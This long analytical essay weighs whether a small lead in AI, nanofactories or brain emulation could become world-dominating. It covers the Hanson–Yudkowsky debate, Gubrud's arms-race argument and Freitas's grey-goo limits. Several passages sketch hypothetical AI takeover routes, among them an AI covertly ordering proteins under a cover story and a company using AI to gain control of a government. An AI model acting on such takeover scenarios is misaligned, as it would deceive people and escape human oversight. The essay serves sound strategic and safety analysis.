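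If a weapon takes a year to design and a day to produce in quantity, a short lead in replication would decide very little, because the side that finishes its design first will have the advantage. Rivals can start designing before they have replicators of their own, so a country that is a week behind in manufacturing could be months ahead in weapons.

That conclusion depends on design staying slow. Yudkowsky thought the world would become much less stable once a competitor had brought its research in-house as well as its manufacturing. If AI did most of the engineering, design time would shrink too, although testing a physical weapon would still take a while. So the objection is a good one when nanofactories rely on human engineers, but it weakens as AI takes over their work.

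### Time to react

Hanson found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario hardest to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would grow far faster than anything before it, and faster than most of the AI researchers he had talked to expected. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly because this timescale was so much shorter than both the usual gap between teams and the time teams need to react.

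The formula for leads supports him on this point. If abilities doubled every year, the leader would be only 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind. The rival would have months to copy the leader, join forces with others or ask a government to step in.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can count on having time to react. His example was a lump of plutonium in which each neutron produces, on average, 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. The number of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second.

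But at 0.06 percent growth per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Plutonium can double its reaction rate in a tenth of a second because each generation lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An industry with the same *k* and a month between rounds of improvement would need 96 years. The warning time therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how strongly one improvement feeds the next. A program can complete a round quickly, whereas mines and chip factories take much longer. This makes Yudkowsky's reply more convincing for AI that improves its own software than for an industry that builds more of itself.

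Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether rivals would notice. Hanson argued that an AI would have trouble secretly building the equipment to take over the world if manufacturing was spread across many places. Yudkowsky thought a clever enough AI could order proteins by mail from commercial laboratories and invent a cover story. Hanson answered that this assumed extraordinary intelligence, since a week-old machine would have to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

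### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

Later in the debate, Hanson complained that people could make any big technology look like a fight to the finish simply by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky replied that technologies differ in how much they favour a single winner. He described three kinds of landscape:

- On smooth ground, nobody comes to dominate, even if all the competitors keep their discoveries to themselves.
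- On steep ground, one competitor will pull ahead through compound growth if they keep secrets, but not if they share.
- On ground with cliffs, sharing may not be enough. Competitors might share everything up to a certain date, and then one further discovery could give somebody the option of taking over the world. A competitor could also leave the agreement and add private discoveries to everyone else's published ones.

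Expectations can decide the outcome on steep ground, because sharing makes the difference there and fear of a race discourages it.

Yudkowsky thought progress in nanotechnology would probably be steep enough to turn a small lead into a large one. But each laboratory worked on a small part of the problem and got much of its progress from the others, and he could imagine designs still being traded after manufacturing had become local. Such sharing might keep any one competitor from getting far ahead.

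Yudkowsky thought AI was a technology in which a small lead could become a large one, for several reasons. The product of AI research can itself do AI research, so improvements feed back more directly. A few deep insights might matter more than in nanotechnology, which would leave larger gaps between projects. He also believed computers were already much more powerful than anyone knew how to exploit, so the right program could suddenly think much faster than people. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 might be enough to run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. Finally, AI programs differed so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned. Hanson replied that claiming AI favoured a single winner far more than any earlier technology required a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

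Several of these reasons look weaker now. Developers did not find a shortcut that let leading AI models run on desktop computers instead of in large data centres. Rivals have also copied important advances quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. OpenAI also claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, one AI can learn a good deal from another.

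Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that such copying probably won't close the gap between leading and trailing developers. The examples also come from a time when people did most of the research, so they are not evidence against Yudkowsky's first reason. AI progress so far looks fast but gradual, though it would look that way even if a sudden jump were coming, until some developer reached it.

### Whether a lead can be decisive without a sudden jump

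In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He assumed a "soft takeoff", a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace of a soft takeoff, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo expected the leading project to keep its discoveries secret, and to increase its lead because it had more ideas to work with.

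Kokotajlo later withdrew this last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared the competitors to two identical cars that speed up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

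To illustrate the mistake, suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks. The follower needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to increase its secret ideas from 300 to 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of overall progress would find this almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

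His correction makes Yudkowsky's point about in-house work more important. A competitor that did all its own research would stay the same amount of time ahead, and each day of that lead would become more valuable as growth accelerated. If it depended on public research instead, its lead would shrink. Gradual progress could therefore still produce a dominant power, but probably one that already did a large share of the world's research.

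Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would have enough. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose view Kokotajlo had set out to challenge, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for instance by using advanced technology to lobby.

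Whether a small lead grows depends largely on how well the leader can keep secrets. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and emigrants had decades to take it abroad. A single company might need to keep its secrets for only a few months. Even successful spying may not save a rival much time. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

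A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* goes further, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so foreign agencies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The commenter is also fairly confident that the leader's better AI would keep out hackers. This is the weak point of the argument, because a rival that stole the leading model would gain a whole research staff at once.

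The need for money also works against secrecy, because a developer that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it for their own research. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, finds it far from obvious that self-improving AI would lock in a lead. One suggestion in the discussion that followed was that developers would use their best models internally and sell weaker ones. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it.

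Catching up in AI models would not necessarily mean catching up in wealth or power. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AI that has begun to reinforce itself, as better AI brings wider use and the proceeds pay for further improvements and still wider use. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that two countries can have equally good models and very different economic results, because one may have many more chips and factories to use the models with. Many people saw DeepSeek's R1 model, which seemed to match American models at a fraction of the cost in January 2025, as a sign that leads in AI soon disappear, but a rival that can copy a model in a day still has to build its own power stations and factories.

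## Molecular manufacturing and the arms race argument

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud considered how factories that could copy themselves would affect the military balance between powers with roughly equal technology and resources. His argument therefore does not depend on one power being far ahead.

At present, a government that wants a larger army has to take money and workers from something else. With self-copying factories, it could double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost. Gubrud thought that keeping forces small under those conditions would be an artificial restraint, and that few governments would maintain it for long without a treaty. He expected the build-up to start slowly, then speed up as other countries noticed and increased their own forces.

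### The cost of starting late

In the build-up Gubrud describes, basic replicators first copy themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, until they run short of materials or energy. They then build more specialised machines, which make the weapons. Each stage might take minutes or hours, so a country could turn all the resources it had set aside into weapons in as little as a day. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need prepared chemicals and special equipment, such as vats of fluid.

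Drexler has defended similar speeds. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he imagines molecular parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres per second, which would let a device carry out 100 million reactions per second. He cuts that figure by a factor of 100 to allow for everything else a factory does. Even then, a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, if it had enough power and cooling.

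While the replicators are multiplying, each generation of delay roughly halves the number a country has relative to its rival. If a generation takes fifteen minutes, a country that starts an hour late has about one-sixteenth as many, and assembling a cabinet can easily take an hour. Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack. A government that suspected its rival of starting could therefore not safely wait to find out.

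If both sides had equal resources, the disadvantage of starting late would not last. If a full build-up takes a day, a country that starts three hours late will be heavily outnumbered for much of that day but roughly equal soon afterwards. But such a brief advantage makes the first day more dangerous, because the leader has to use it quickly or lose it.

Gubrud expected the race to continue even after both sides ran out of materials at home. Each would keep redesigning its weapons in response to the other's, and would look for more matter and energy in places nobody owned, such as the deep sea and outer space.

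### Weapons at close quarters

Gubrud worried most about those unowned places. He thought that swarms of tiny sensors would eventually make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine, so submarines would no longer deter a first strike. He also thought both sides would fill the oceans with small weapons, until opposing machines were close together throughout the sea.

Forces mixed together like this would favour a surprise attack. An attacker could send a coded order in advance for every weapon to strike its nearest enemy at the same moment. The defender's machines might have instructions to hit back, but a warning can travel no faster than light, and computers need time to act on it. The closer the two sides are, the less a warning helps. Suppose opposing weapons in orbit are 10 metres apart and fire projectiles at a kilometre per second. The projectiles would arrive in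 a hundredth of a second, in which time a radio signal travels only 3,000 kilometres. Much of the defender's fleet could be destroyed before a warning reached the rest.

Gubrud considered orbit even more dangerous than the sea, because some weapons there could use beams that travel at or near the speed of light. Along land borders, the distance between an attacker's missiles and the defender's main bases would limit how fast an attack could happen. Even so, a country might suffer enormous damage in the first minutes of a war unless it attacked first.

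Two powers that kept their forces far apart would have more warning. Gubrud conceded that settlements far out in space might one day be beyond the reach of a first strike, but he expected the dispute over who owned space to come long before then.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A country with a few hundred nuclear warheads can threaten its enemy's cities even if its other forces are badly outnumbered. Gubrud expected this threat to deter attacks until nanotechnology was very advanced, when he thought limited arsenals could lose much of their power. Replicating machines could dig deep, scattered shelters for an entire population within days and build interceptors in almost any number. Sabotage devices the size of insects could enter an enemy's missile bases and disable the weapons all at once.

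Such devices would also make it harder to tell peace from war. Gubrud observed that governments have usually tolerated peacetime spying, or at least have not treated it as grounds for a nuclear strike. But a country that found tiny foreign machines around its missiles might get no further warning before losing them.

This only works against a nuclear power that doesn't adapt or expand its arsenal. Defence against nuclear missiles has to be almost perfect, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. An attacker can set warheads to explode when intercepted, which clears a path for others. A threatened country can also build more warheads. Gubrud estimated that, without any new technology, China or India could have tens of thousands within about a decade, and the United States hundreds of thousands. He could imagine arsenals of millions built with molecular manufacturing,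 including bombs designed to spread enough radiation to disable nanomachines.

The same factories might help more countries get nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy guessed that centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products of molecular manufacturing, because they would become much easier to make. Nuclear weapons might therefore become more numerous rather than obsolete, and a first strike would then remain extremely risky for the attacker as well.

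### Why fear of a lead would be enough

Gubrud believed that a country with a large enough technological lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he doubted that any country would get that far ahead. Laboratories all over the world were already working on the early steps, and he expected the cost of finishing first to rise steeply with each year gained. The United States might spend a fortune and end up only a few years ahead of countries that could not afford a crash programme. The leader would then have to risk attacking a nuclear power that had not provoked it, which Gubrud thought democratic politicians would find abhorrent.

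Gubrud expected a race anyway, because governments would fear that a rival might get such a lead and would want to prevent it. Evidence that technological leads are usually short counts against predictions that one country will come to dominate, but it does not answer his argument, in which short leads give governments a reason to hurry.

But by Gubrud's own definition of a stable arms race, governments have little reason to speed up if they expect their rivals to match any extra effort. His argument depends on doubling being so fast that governments never come to expect this, or do so only after a very dangerous period.

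Gubrud's precedent was the period between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Through the 1950s, the American military planned to strike first with everything it had if a major war looked inevitable, and it kept those plans even after the Soviet Union could strike back. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time to minutes. Both sides came to accept only after the crisis that neither could win, though they kept adding missiles for decades.

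The precedent is also somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that time to disarm the Soviet Union. The two countries did not fight each other directly during the rest of the Cold War. Gubrud would reply that they were lucky. By his account, Soviet forces in Cuba had orders to use their nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked, and Kennedy's senior military advisers were urging him to attack. Governments in a race between replicators would also have far less than thirteen years to learn caution.

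### The argument from lost trade

Gubrud also expected trouble for a reason that does not depend on how fast weapons multiply. If every country can make what it needs from local materials, international trade will shrink, and countries will have less of a shared interest in keeping the world stable. He expected this to happen just as machines put large numbers of people out of work and the seabed, Antarctica and space became worth fighting over. Countries that had lived by selling labour or raw materials would have little left to offer, and might have to become clients of a major power to get the new technology.

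In the 2005 essay for IEET, Treder wrote that two things had prevented a third world war, the certainty that both sides would be destroyed and the growing dependence of countries on each other. He thought molecular manufacturing threatened both. His example was China, which then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment. He feared that if foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods, the economic turmoil could lead to violence.

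The historical evidence for this argument is weak. In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and the two countries were at war a year later. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and avoided a direct war for more than forty years, probably because of nuclear weapons. Trade may still make war less likely on average, since a war with a major customer is expensive. The effect of trade alone is hard to measure, because countries that trade heavily with each other are often allies or have similar governments.

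Dependence on trade can even be a reason to fight. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. That December, it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. A Japan that could make its own fuel would have had one less reason for war. Treder himself pictured industrial countries that no longer needed imported oil. Self-sufficiency would remove some causes of war along with some restraints on it, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger. The argument also assumes that countries would give up trade, which Hanson disputes.

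### Drexler's leading force

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler assumed that somebody would develop assemblers first, and that a government or group of governments would control this "leading force". He hoped that democracies would control it together. They could begin with assemblers of limited ability in sealed laboratories, and use their head start to prepare defences before anybody else had dangerous replicators.

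Those defences would include "active shields", automated systems that would hunt hostile replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Drexler wanted engineers to design them to be of little use for attack, but rivals might not be convinced. Gubrud pointed out that even shelters for civilians would alarm other nuclear powers, because a country whose people can survive retaliation has less to fear from striking first. American missile defences worry China for a similar reason.

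By 2015 Drexler put more weight on cooperation. He told Open Philanthropy that countries would be wise to develop the technology openly and together. He thought governments could probably control access to nanofactories much as they control access to nuclear weapons, but that existing policies offered no good way to stop a country from developing its own. He also worried about treating the whole subject as a matter of arms control. Cheap energy, clean water and plentiful materials might remove some of the pressures behind future wars, and governments that planned for conflicts over scarce resources could take needless risks.

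### Runaway replicators and their limits

The replicators that Drexler's shields were meant to stop became the best-known danger of nanotechnology, known as "grey goo". These tiny machines would live off the environment and turn plants and animals into copies of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly this "ecophagy" (eating of the environment) could happen.

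Freitas began with a replicator of about 70 million atoms. He estimated from the speed of the molecular arms in Drexler's designs that it might copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. Living things on Earth weigh about five trillion tons in total, of which 23 percent is carbon. Starting from one replicator, the population would have to double about 109 times to use up that carbon, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling. Freitas got a little over two hours because he assumed that each new part starts work before the copy is complete.

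Freitas then looked for anything that would slow the process down. Distance would matter little. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only six hours if released at 10,000 evenly spaced points. Shortages of particular elements would matter more. By share of weight, Drexler's designs contain 19 to 41 times as much sulphur as living matter, so replicators built that way might spend most of their time waiting for sulphur. Freitas thought better designs could avoid some of these shortages. Energy might also run short before the replicators had used all the carbon, because diamond-like materials hold more chemical energy than the plants and animals they would be made from.

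Heat is the firmest limit on how fast replicators could multiply. Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would typically release about 100 megajoules, and each doubling releases about as much heat as all the earlier ones together. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to limit the replicators' growth when they weigh 0.001 percent as much as all living things. The remaining 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of half an hour, and they raise the average temperature to 27°C, about 19 degrees above the starting point in his simple model. Replicators that kept the warming to about 4 degrees would need about 20 months.

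Freitas concluded that anyone watching for the heat could detect an outbreak early, because faster replicators would run hotter. The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought that much more efficient chemistry might one day release only 0.1. The final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

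Heat and energy would limit Gubrud's arms build-up too. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a million tons of weapons, about the weight of ten of the largest aircraft carriers, in a day would take 1.2 terawatts. That is more than twice the average output of all the power stations in the United States. Over 100 days, a dozen large power stations would be enough. The replicators could build solar panels first, but the panels would have to cover an area roughly the size of Wales to power a one-day build-up, and satellites would see them. With the more efficient chemistry, a single large power station could supply the one-day build-up. Gubrud's one-day timetable therefore looks unlikely for early systems, unless a country already has a great deal of spare power, though a build-up lasting a few months would still be much faster than any in history.

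### Factories without free-roaming replicators

Drexler later regretted the attention that grey goo received, and complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published shortly before, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that copy themselves in the wild, and that factories would be simpler and more efficient.

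Freitas and Merkle repeat the Center's list of what grey goo would need. A single tiny machine would have to move about, protect itself from sunlight and stray chemicals, carry complete blueprints and the computers to read them, digest whatever it found, and build a copy of itself. A nanofactory's fabricators would only do the building. If one came loose, it would stop working, like an unplugged drill, so an accident could not produce grey goo. Somebody might still build it on purpose, perhaps for blackmail.

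Drexler's factory design does not slow an arms race. Freitas and Merkle explain that no single device in the factory can copy itself, but the devices together can make every part of another factory. The number of factories can still double as fast as energy and materials allow. Drexler knew this. He thought weapons would be easier to build than free-roaming replicators and more likely to attract money, and he wanted the debate to be about military competition.

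Drexler also proposed nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of harmless products. Converting one to make weapons would require tools about as capable as an unrestricted nanofactory. This restriction might keep criminals and hobbyists from making weapons, but it would do much less to stop a government that designed its own factories.

### The dispute over feasibility

Everything so far assumes that molecular manufacturing is possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it was not. A chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control them all, and the fingers would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because they would be made of atoms, and the atom they were carrying might bond to them and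 not come off.

Drexler and his colleagues answered that they had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, hold molecules in the right position and let them react, without controlling each atom separately. In an exchange of letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or most other industrial materials. Drexler said that his mature factories would be dry and would use machinery to bring reactive molecules together. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction.

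Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler complained to Open Philanthropy that Smalley had criticised a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, which Drexler's first book had said could not exist. The device Drexler wanted to start with would work in liquid, like a very fine 3D printer. It would remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on a surface, and a molecule drifting in the liquid would attach there. This avoids the sticky fingers problem because the device never picks up molecules, but engineers would still have to get from soft machines in liquid to hard machines in a dry factory. Smalley's last objection applies to the dry factory, and nobody has yet disproved it by building one.

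In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress. It devoted four pages to the subject and reached no verdict. The committee said one difficulty was that Drexler's work fell between science, which looks for new knowledge, and engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The Royal Society was more dismissive, but Open Philanthropy pointed out that the Society's report hardly touched on the subject and seemed to be discussing Drexler's earlier assemblers rather than his factories.

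Most of the scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 assessment thought some form of molecular manufacturing was plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how much. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. Drexler and Phoenix thought a well-funded programme might succeed within a decade, while the others expected it to take longer. They agreed that the technology would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed it in secret.

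### What laboratories have managed to build

Moriarty had already tried the first step. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle began collaborating to develop nanofactories made of diamond-like materials, which they hoped to sell by 2030. They designed a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In their first simulations, the best version of the tool pulled the atoms away again four times out of five, although later, more detailed simulations gave better results. Two such tools could also stick together if they touched.

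The experiments never got as far as testing the tool. From 2008, Moriarty's team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. The microscope's tip has to be sharp to a single atom. Researchers can repair a damaged tip on silicon by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny switch by pushing atoms with the tip. This was chemistry done by mechanical force, but it was still far from building a machine.

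Other approaches have gone further. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. Another team built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a molecule, moves it and puts it down. None of these devices can copy itself, and nobody has built a nanofactory.

One computational physicist concluded from this record in 2023 that diamond-like nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all. The main reply was that research would speed up, because a million superintelligent AIs might do in a few years what people could not do in decades, and they could search through many materials other than diamond. The critic who made this reply gave about even odds that somebody would eventually build a very powerful nanofactory of some kind, but only about 5 percent that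 it would be diamond-like. The physicist answered that even a brilliant AI would have to wait for samples and equipment and would lose time to failed experiments, and that an automated laboratory would take a long time to build.

Both are probably right about part of the problem. Moriarty's difficulty was practical, and no amount of calculation beforehand would have removed it. But sixty years is an extrapolation from a tiny field, and a large programme with strong AI would go faster. How much faster depends mainly on how long each experiment takes. Because the field is so small, its slow progress is weak evidence that the goal is impossible.

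### Whether the first nanofactories would be fast

Even a working nanofactory might change little at first. Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* replies to the writer Michael Anissimov, who feared that the first model would spread almost exponentially. The reply predicts that early machines will be expensive and unreliable. Skilled scientists will have to guide them through thousands of steps to make anything, and a machine will probably break down before it finishes copying itself.

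The comparison is with ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in the 1940s. Its owners did not have to worry about internet viruses, which became possible only after decades of further development. Physical industry has also improved much more slowly than computers. A person who received an advanced nanofactory today would be like someone in 1946 with a modern supercomputer but no software, who had to enter every program by hand.

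If this is right, the doubling time will shrink over many generations of machines instead of dropping suddenly to fifteen minutes. When factories take a year to double, a country a month behind has almost nothing to fear from the delay. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* also treats the time it takes to reach exponential manufacturing as a major unknown in judging the risks, and lists an arms race leading to global war among them.

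The Foresight reply adds that the governments of the major powers will probably develop molecular manufacturing first. They already have nuclear weapons, watch each other closely and have little reason to upset a world order that suits them. This is a good answer to fears about terrorists or small states, but not to Gubrud's argument. He expected those same powers to be the main competitors and thought they would race out of fear, whether or not they liked the existing order.

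The slow start also depends on how much AI can do when nanofactories arrive. According to the Foresight reply, fairly capable AI should be helping with the design work by then, so development would take less time than the decades computers needed. Gubrud had written that if replicating factories came early, the world would have time to get used to them. If they came after advanced AI, which could design the products and run the factories, he thought the step from first success to full-scale production would probably be too quick for anyone to control.

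## Brain emulations and the one-day lead

A nanofactory copies machines, but somebody still has to design what the machines make. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might arrive without a sudden winner mainly because of this design work. Brain emulation would weaken his reason, because the owner of an emulated engineer could copy it, run the copies faster than any living person thinks, and have them improve the software they run on. The owner could then do research in-house as well as manufacturing.

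### What a day is worth

Yudkowsky set his example in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology and therefore very powerful computers. Many states and other groups are racing to produce a usable emulation, and one team succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers still have problems, but they are sane enough to start fixing them. The other teams' emulations suffer seizures and memory faults and cannot do useful research.

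The value of that day depends on how fast the emulations run:

| Speed compared with a living brain | Work each emulation can do in one day |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 14 minutes |
| The same | 1 day |
| 100 times | 100 days |
| 10,000 times | 27 years |
| 1 million times | 2,700 years |

Yudkowsky supposed that the emulations would start at 10,000 times human speed, so each would have 1.1 years to work in the first hour. By the end of that hour they might have found a way to run at 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later at a million. Each would then have 11 years to work in the second hour and about 2,500 years in the remaining 22 hours.

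He also gave a milder example, in which one state learns how to make its emulations think 50 percent faster and its rivals learn to do the same fifty minutes later. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year for the emulations, so the leader gets an extra half-year of work. If its researchers use the time to find two more improvements of the same size, they will think 3.4 times as fast as at the start.

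The teams could agree to publish every improvement, but each would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run its emulations ten times as fast. A partner with such a secret could be far ahead by the end of the day.

Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought somebody would build a dangerous AI first. The example also counts only thinking time. Equipment would still run at its ordinary speed, so an hour-long calculation would feel like more than a year to a researcher thinking at 10,000 times human speed. Hanson calculated that an emulation in a robot body 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times as fast as a person, but chemical reactions would still take as long as they do now. Research on the emulations themselves would be slowed least, because the test subject is a program that runs as fast as the researchers do. The 27 years are therefore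 a better guide to how much the emulations could improve themselves than to how many weapons they could test.

### Which technology arrives last

An emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would do only about 14 minutes of human work during a one-day lead. Yudkowsky accepted that if emulations arrive while computers are still too slow to run them quickly, the first team gains no special advantage. Running many slow copies would not help much, since extra copies need extra computers.

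An emulation needs a scan of a brain, a model that turns the scan into a working program, and a computer to run it. Hanson discussed the order in which these three might arrive when he and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), he still considered it unlikely that one team would find an AI design good enough to take it from tiny to dominating the world within weeks. But during the debate he conceded that emulation could produce something close to what Yudkowsky feared.

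His reason was that an emulation that is almost right is useless. He compared it to a message from aliens that looks like noise until somebody finds the code, after which it delivers a flood of technical secrets. What happens next depends on which part was missing:

- If computing arrives last, the first emulations will be slow or expensive. Everyone will see them coming, and they will enter the economy gradually as computers get cheaper.
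- If scanning arrives last, Hanson expected a large consortium to form and pay for the final scan, so no single group would gain much of a lead.
- If modelling arrives last, the date is hard to predict. One group could suddenly have a working emulation and enough cheap computers to run a huge number of fast copies, which could bring it enormous wealth.

Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. To estimate the odds, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute simulated 100,000 possible futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), drawing at random the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, and the progress of computing, scanning and neuroscience. Computing arrived last in 56 percent of the successful cases, neuroscience (the modelling step) in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.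 When he used different historical data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of cases and computing in only 32 percent. Which technology most often came last therefore depended on which price data he used, and many of the other inputs were his own guesses.

Sandberg's cost estimates are more informative. When computing came last, a million dollars' worth of computing could run at most one emulation. When neuroscience or scanning came last, it could often run hundreds, and in extreme cases billions or more. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which arise when the brain turns out to be simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes after decades of progress in computing.

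If computers keep improving, delaying emulation research makes the arrival of emulations more sudden. For this reason, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it might help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people's scans would then be ready when the modelling worked, so the first population of emulations would be larger.

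### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson began to work out the economics of brain emulation long before these debates, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't mind being one of many. She will agree to be copied if the copy can earn enough to find life worth living, and an investor may lend the copy the money for its computer. As long as wages stay above that minimum, she has reason to agree to another copy. Wages for contract lawyers soon fall to about the lowest that any such emulation will accept. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the new ones are copies of the same woman.

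Total wealth would still rise, because emulations would do so much more work. People who owned shares or land could grow richer while their wages collapsed. But the first emulations might have a lasting advantage. If scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Hanson expected this advantage to grow the longer politicians delayed the technology. He saw no clear military consequences beyond the danger of sudden change. Soldiers with backup copies would be cheaper labour, but that would not make attack easier than defence.

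In 2008 Hanson described how the race to build brain emulations might go. Dozens of groups would try once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead of the next group. Its first emulations would cost more than the workers they could replace, so it would spend its lead making them cheaper and start selling their labour as soon as that was profitable. Customers and regulators would take months or years to adjust. The leader might make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain was in the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson could not see how the leader would take over the world.

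At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would do 10,000 years of work during a one-year lead. Hanson's forecast is therefore reassuring only if early emulations are as expensive as he assumed.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, thought the leader would use its emulations to improve emulation. He put the argument in a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, and let *h* be the project's computing hardware. Let *e* be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows. Then

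d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

From any starting point, ten times as much hardware makes knowledge grow ten times as fast. Suppose a project with 1,000 human researchers gets enough computers to run a million emulations at human speed. If the emulations could divide the work perfectly, which they could not, they would do a year of the human researchers' work in about nine hours. Shulman pointed out that a government could supply the computers immediately from the country's existing data centres.

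Hanson replied that this research would cost the leader the rent it could have earned on the copies doing it, and that anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that a rival without a good emulation design would have to hire people, and would get far less research for each dollar.

Hanson's reply is strongest when computers are scarce, because the leader then has to choose between selling labour and doing research. If computers are plentiful, the leader can do both. It may not want to rent out every copy anyway, since that would lower the price. The disagreement therefore also depends on whether computing becomes cheap before or after the first good emulation.

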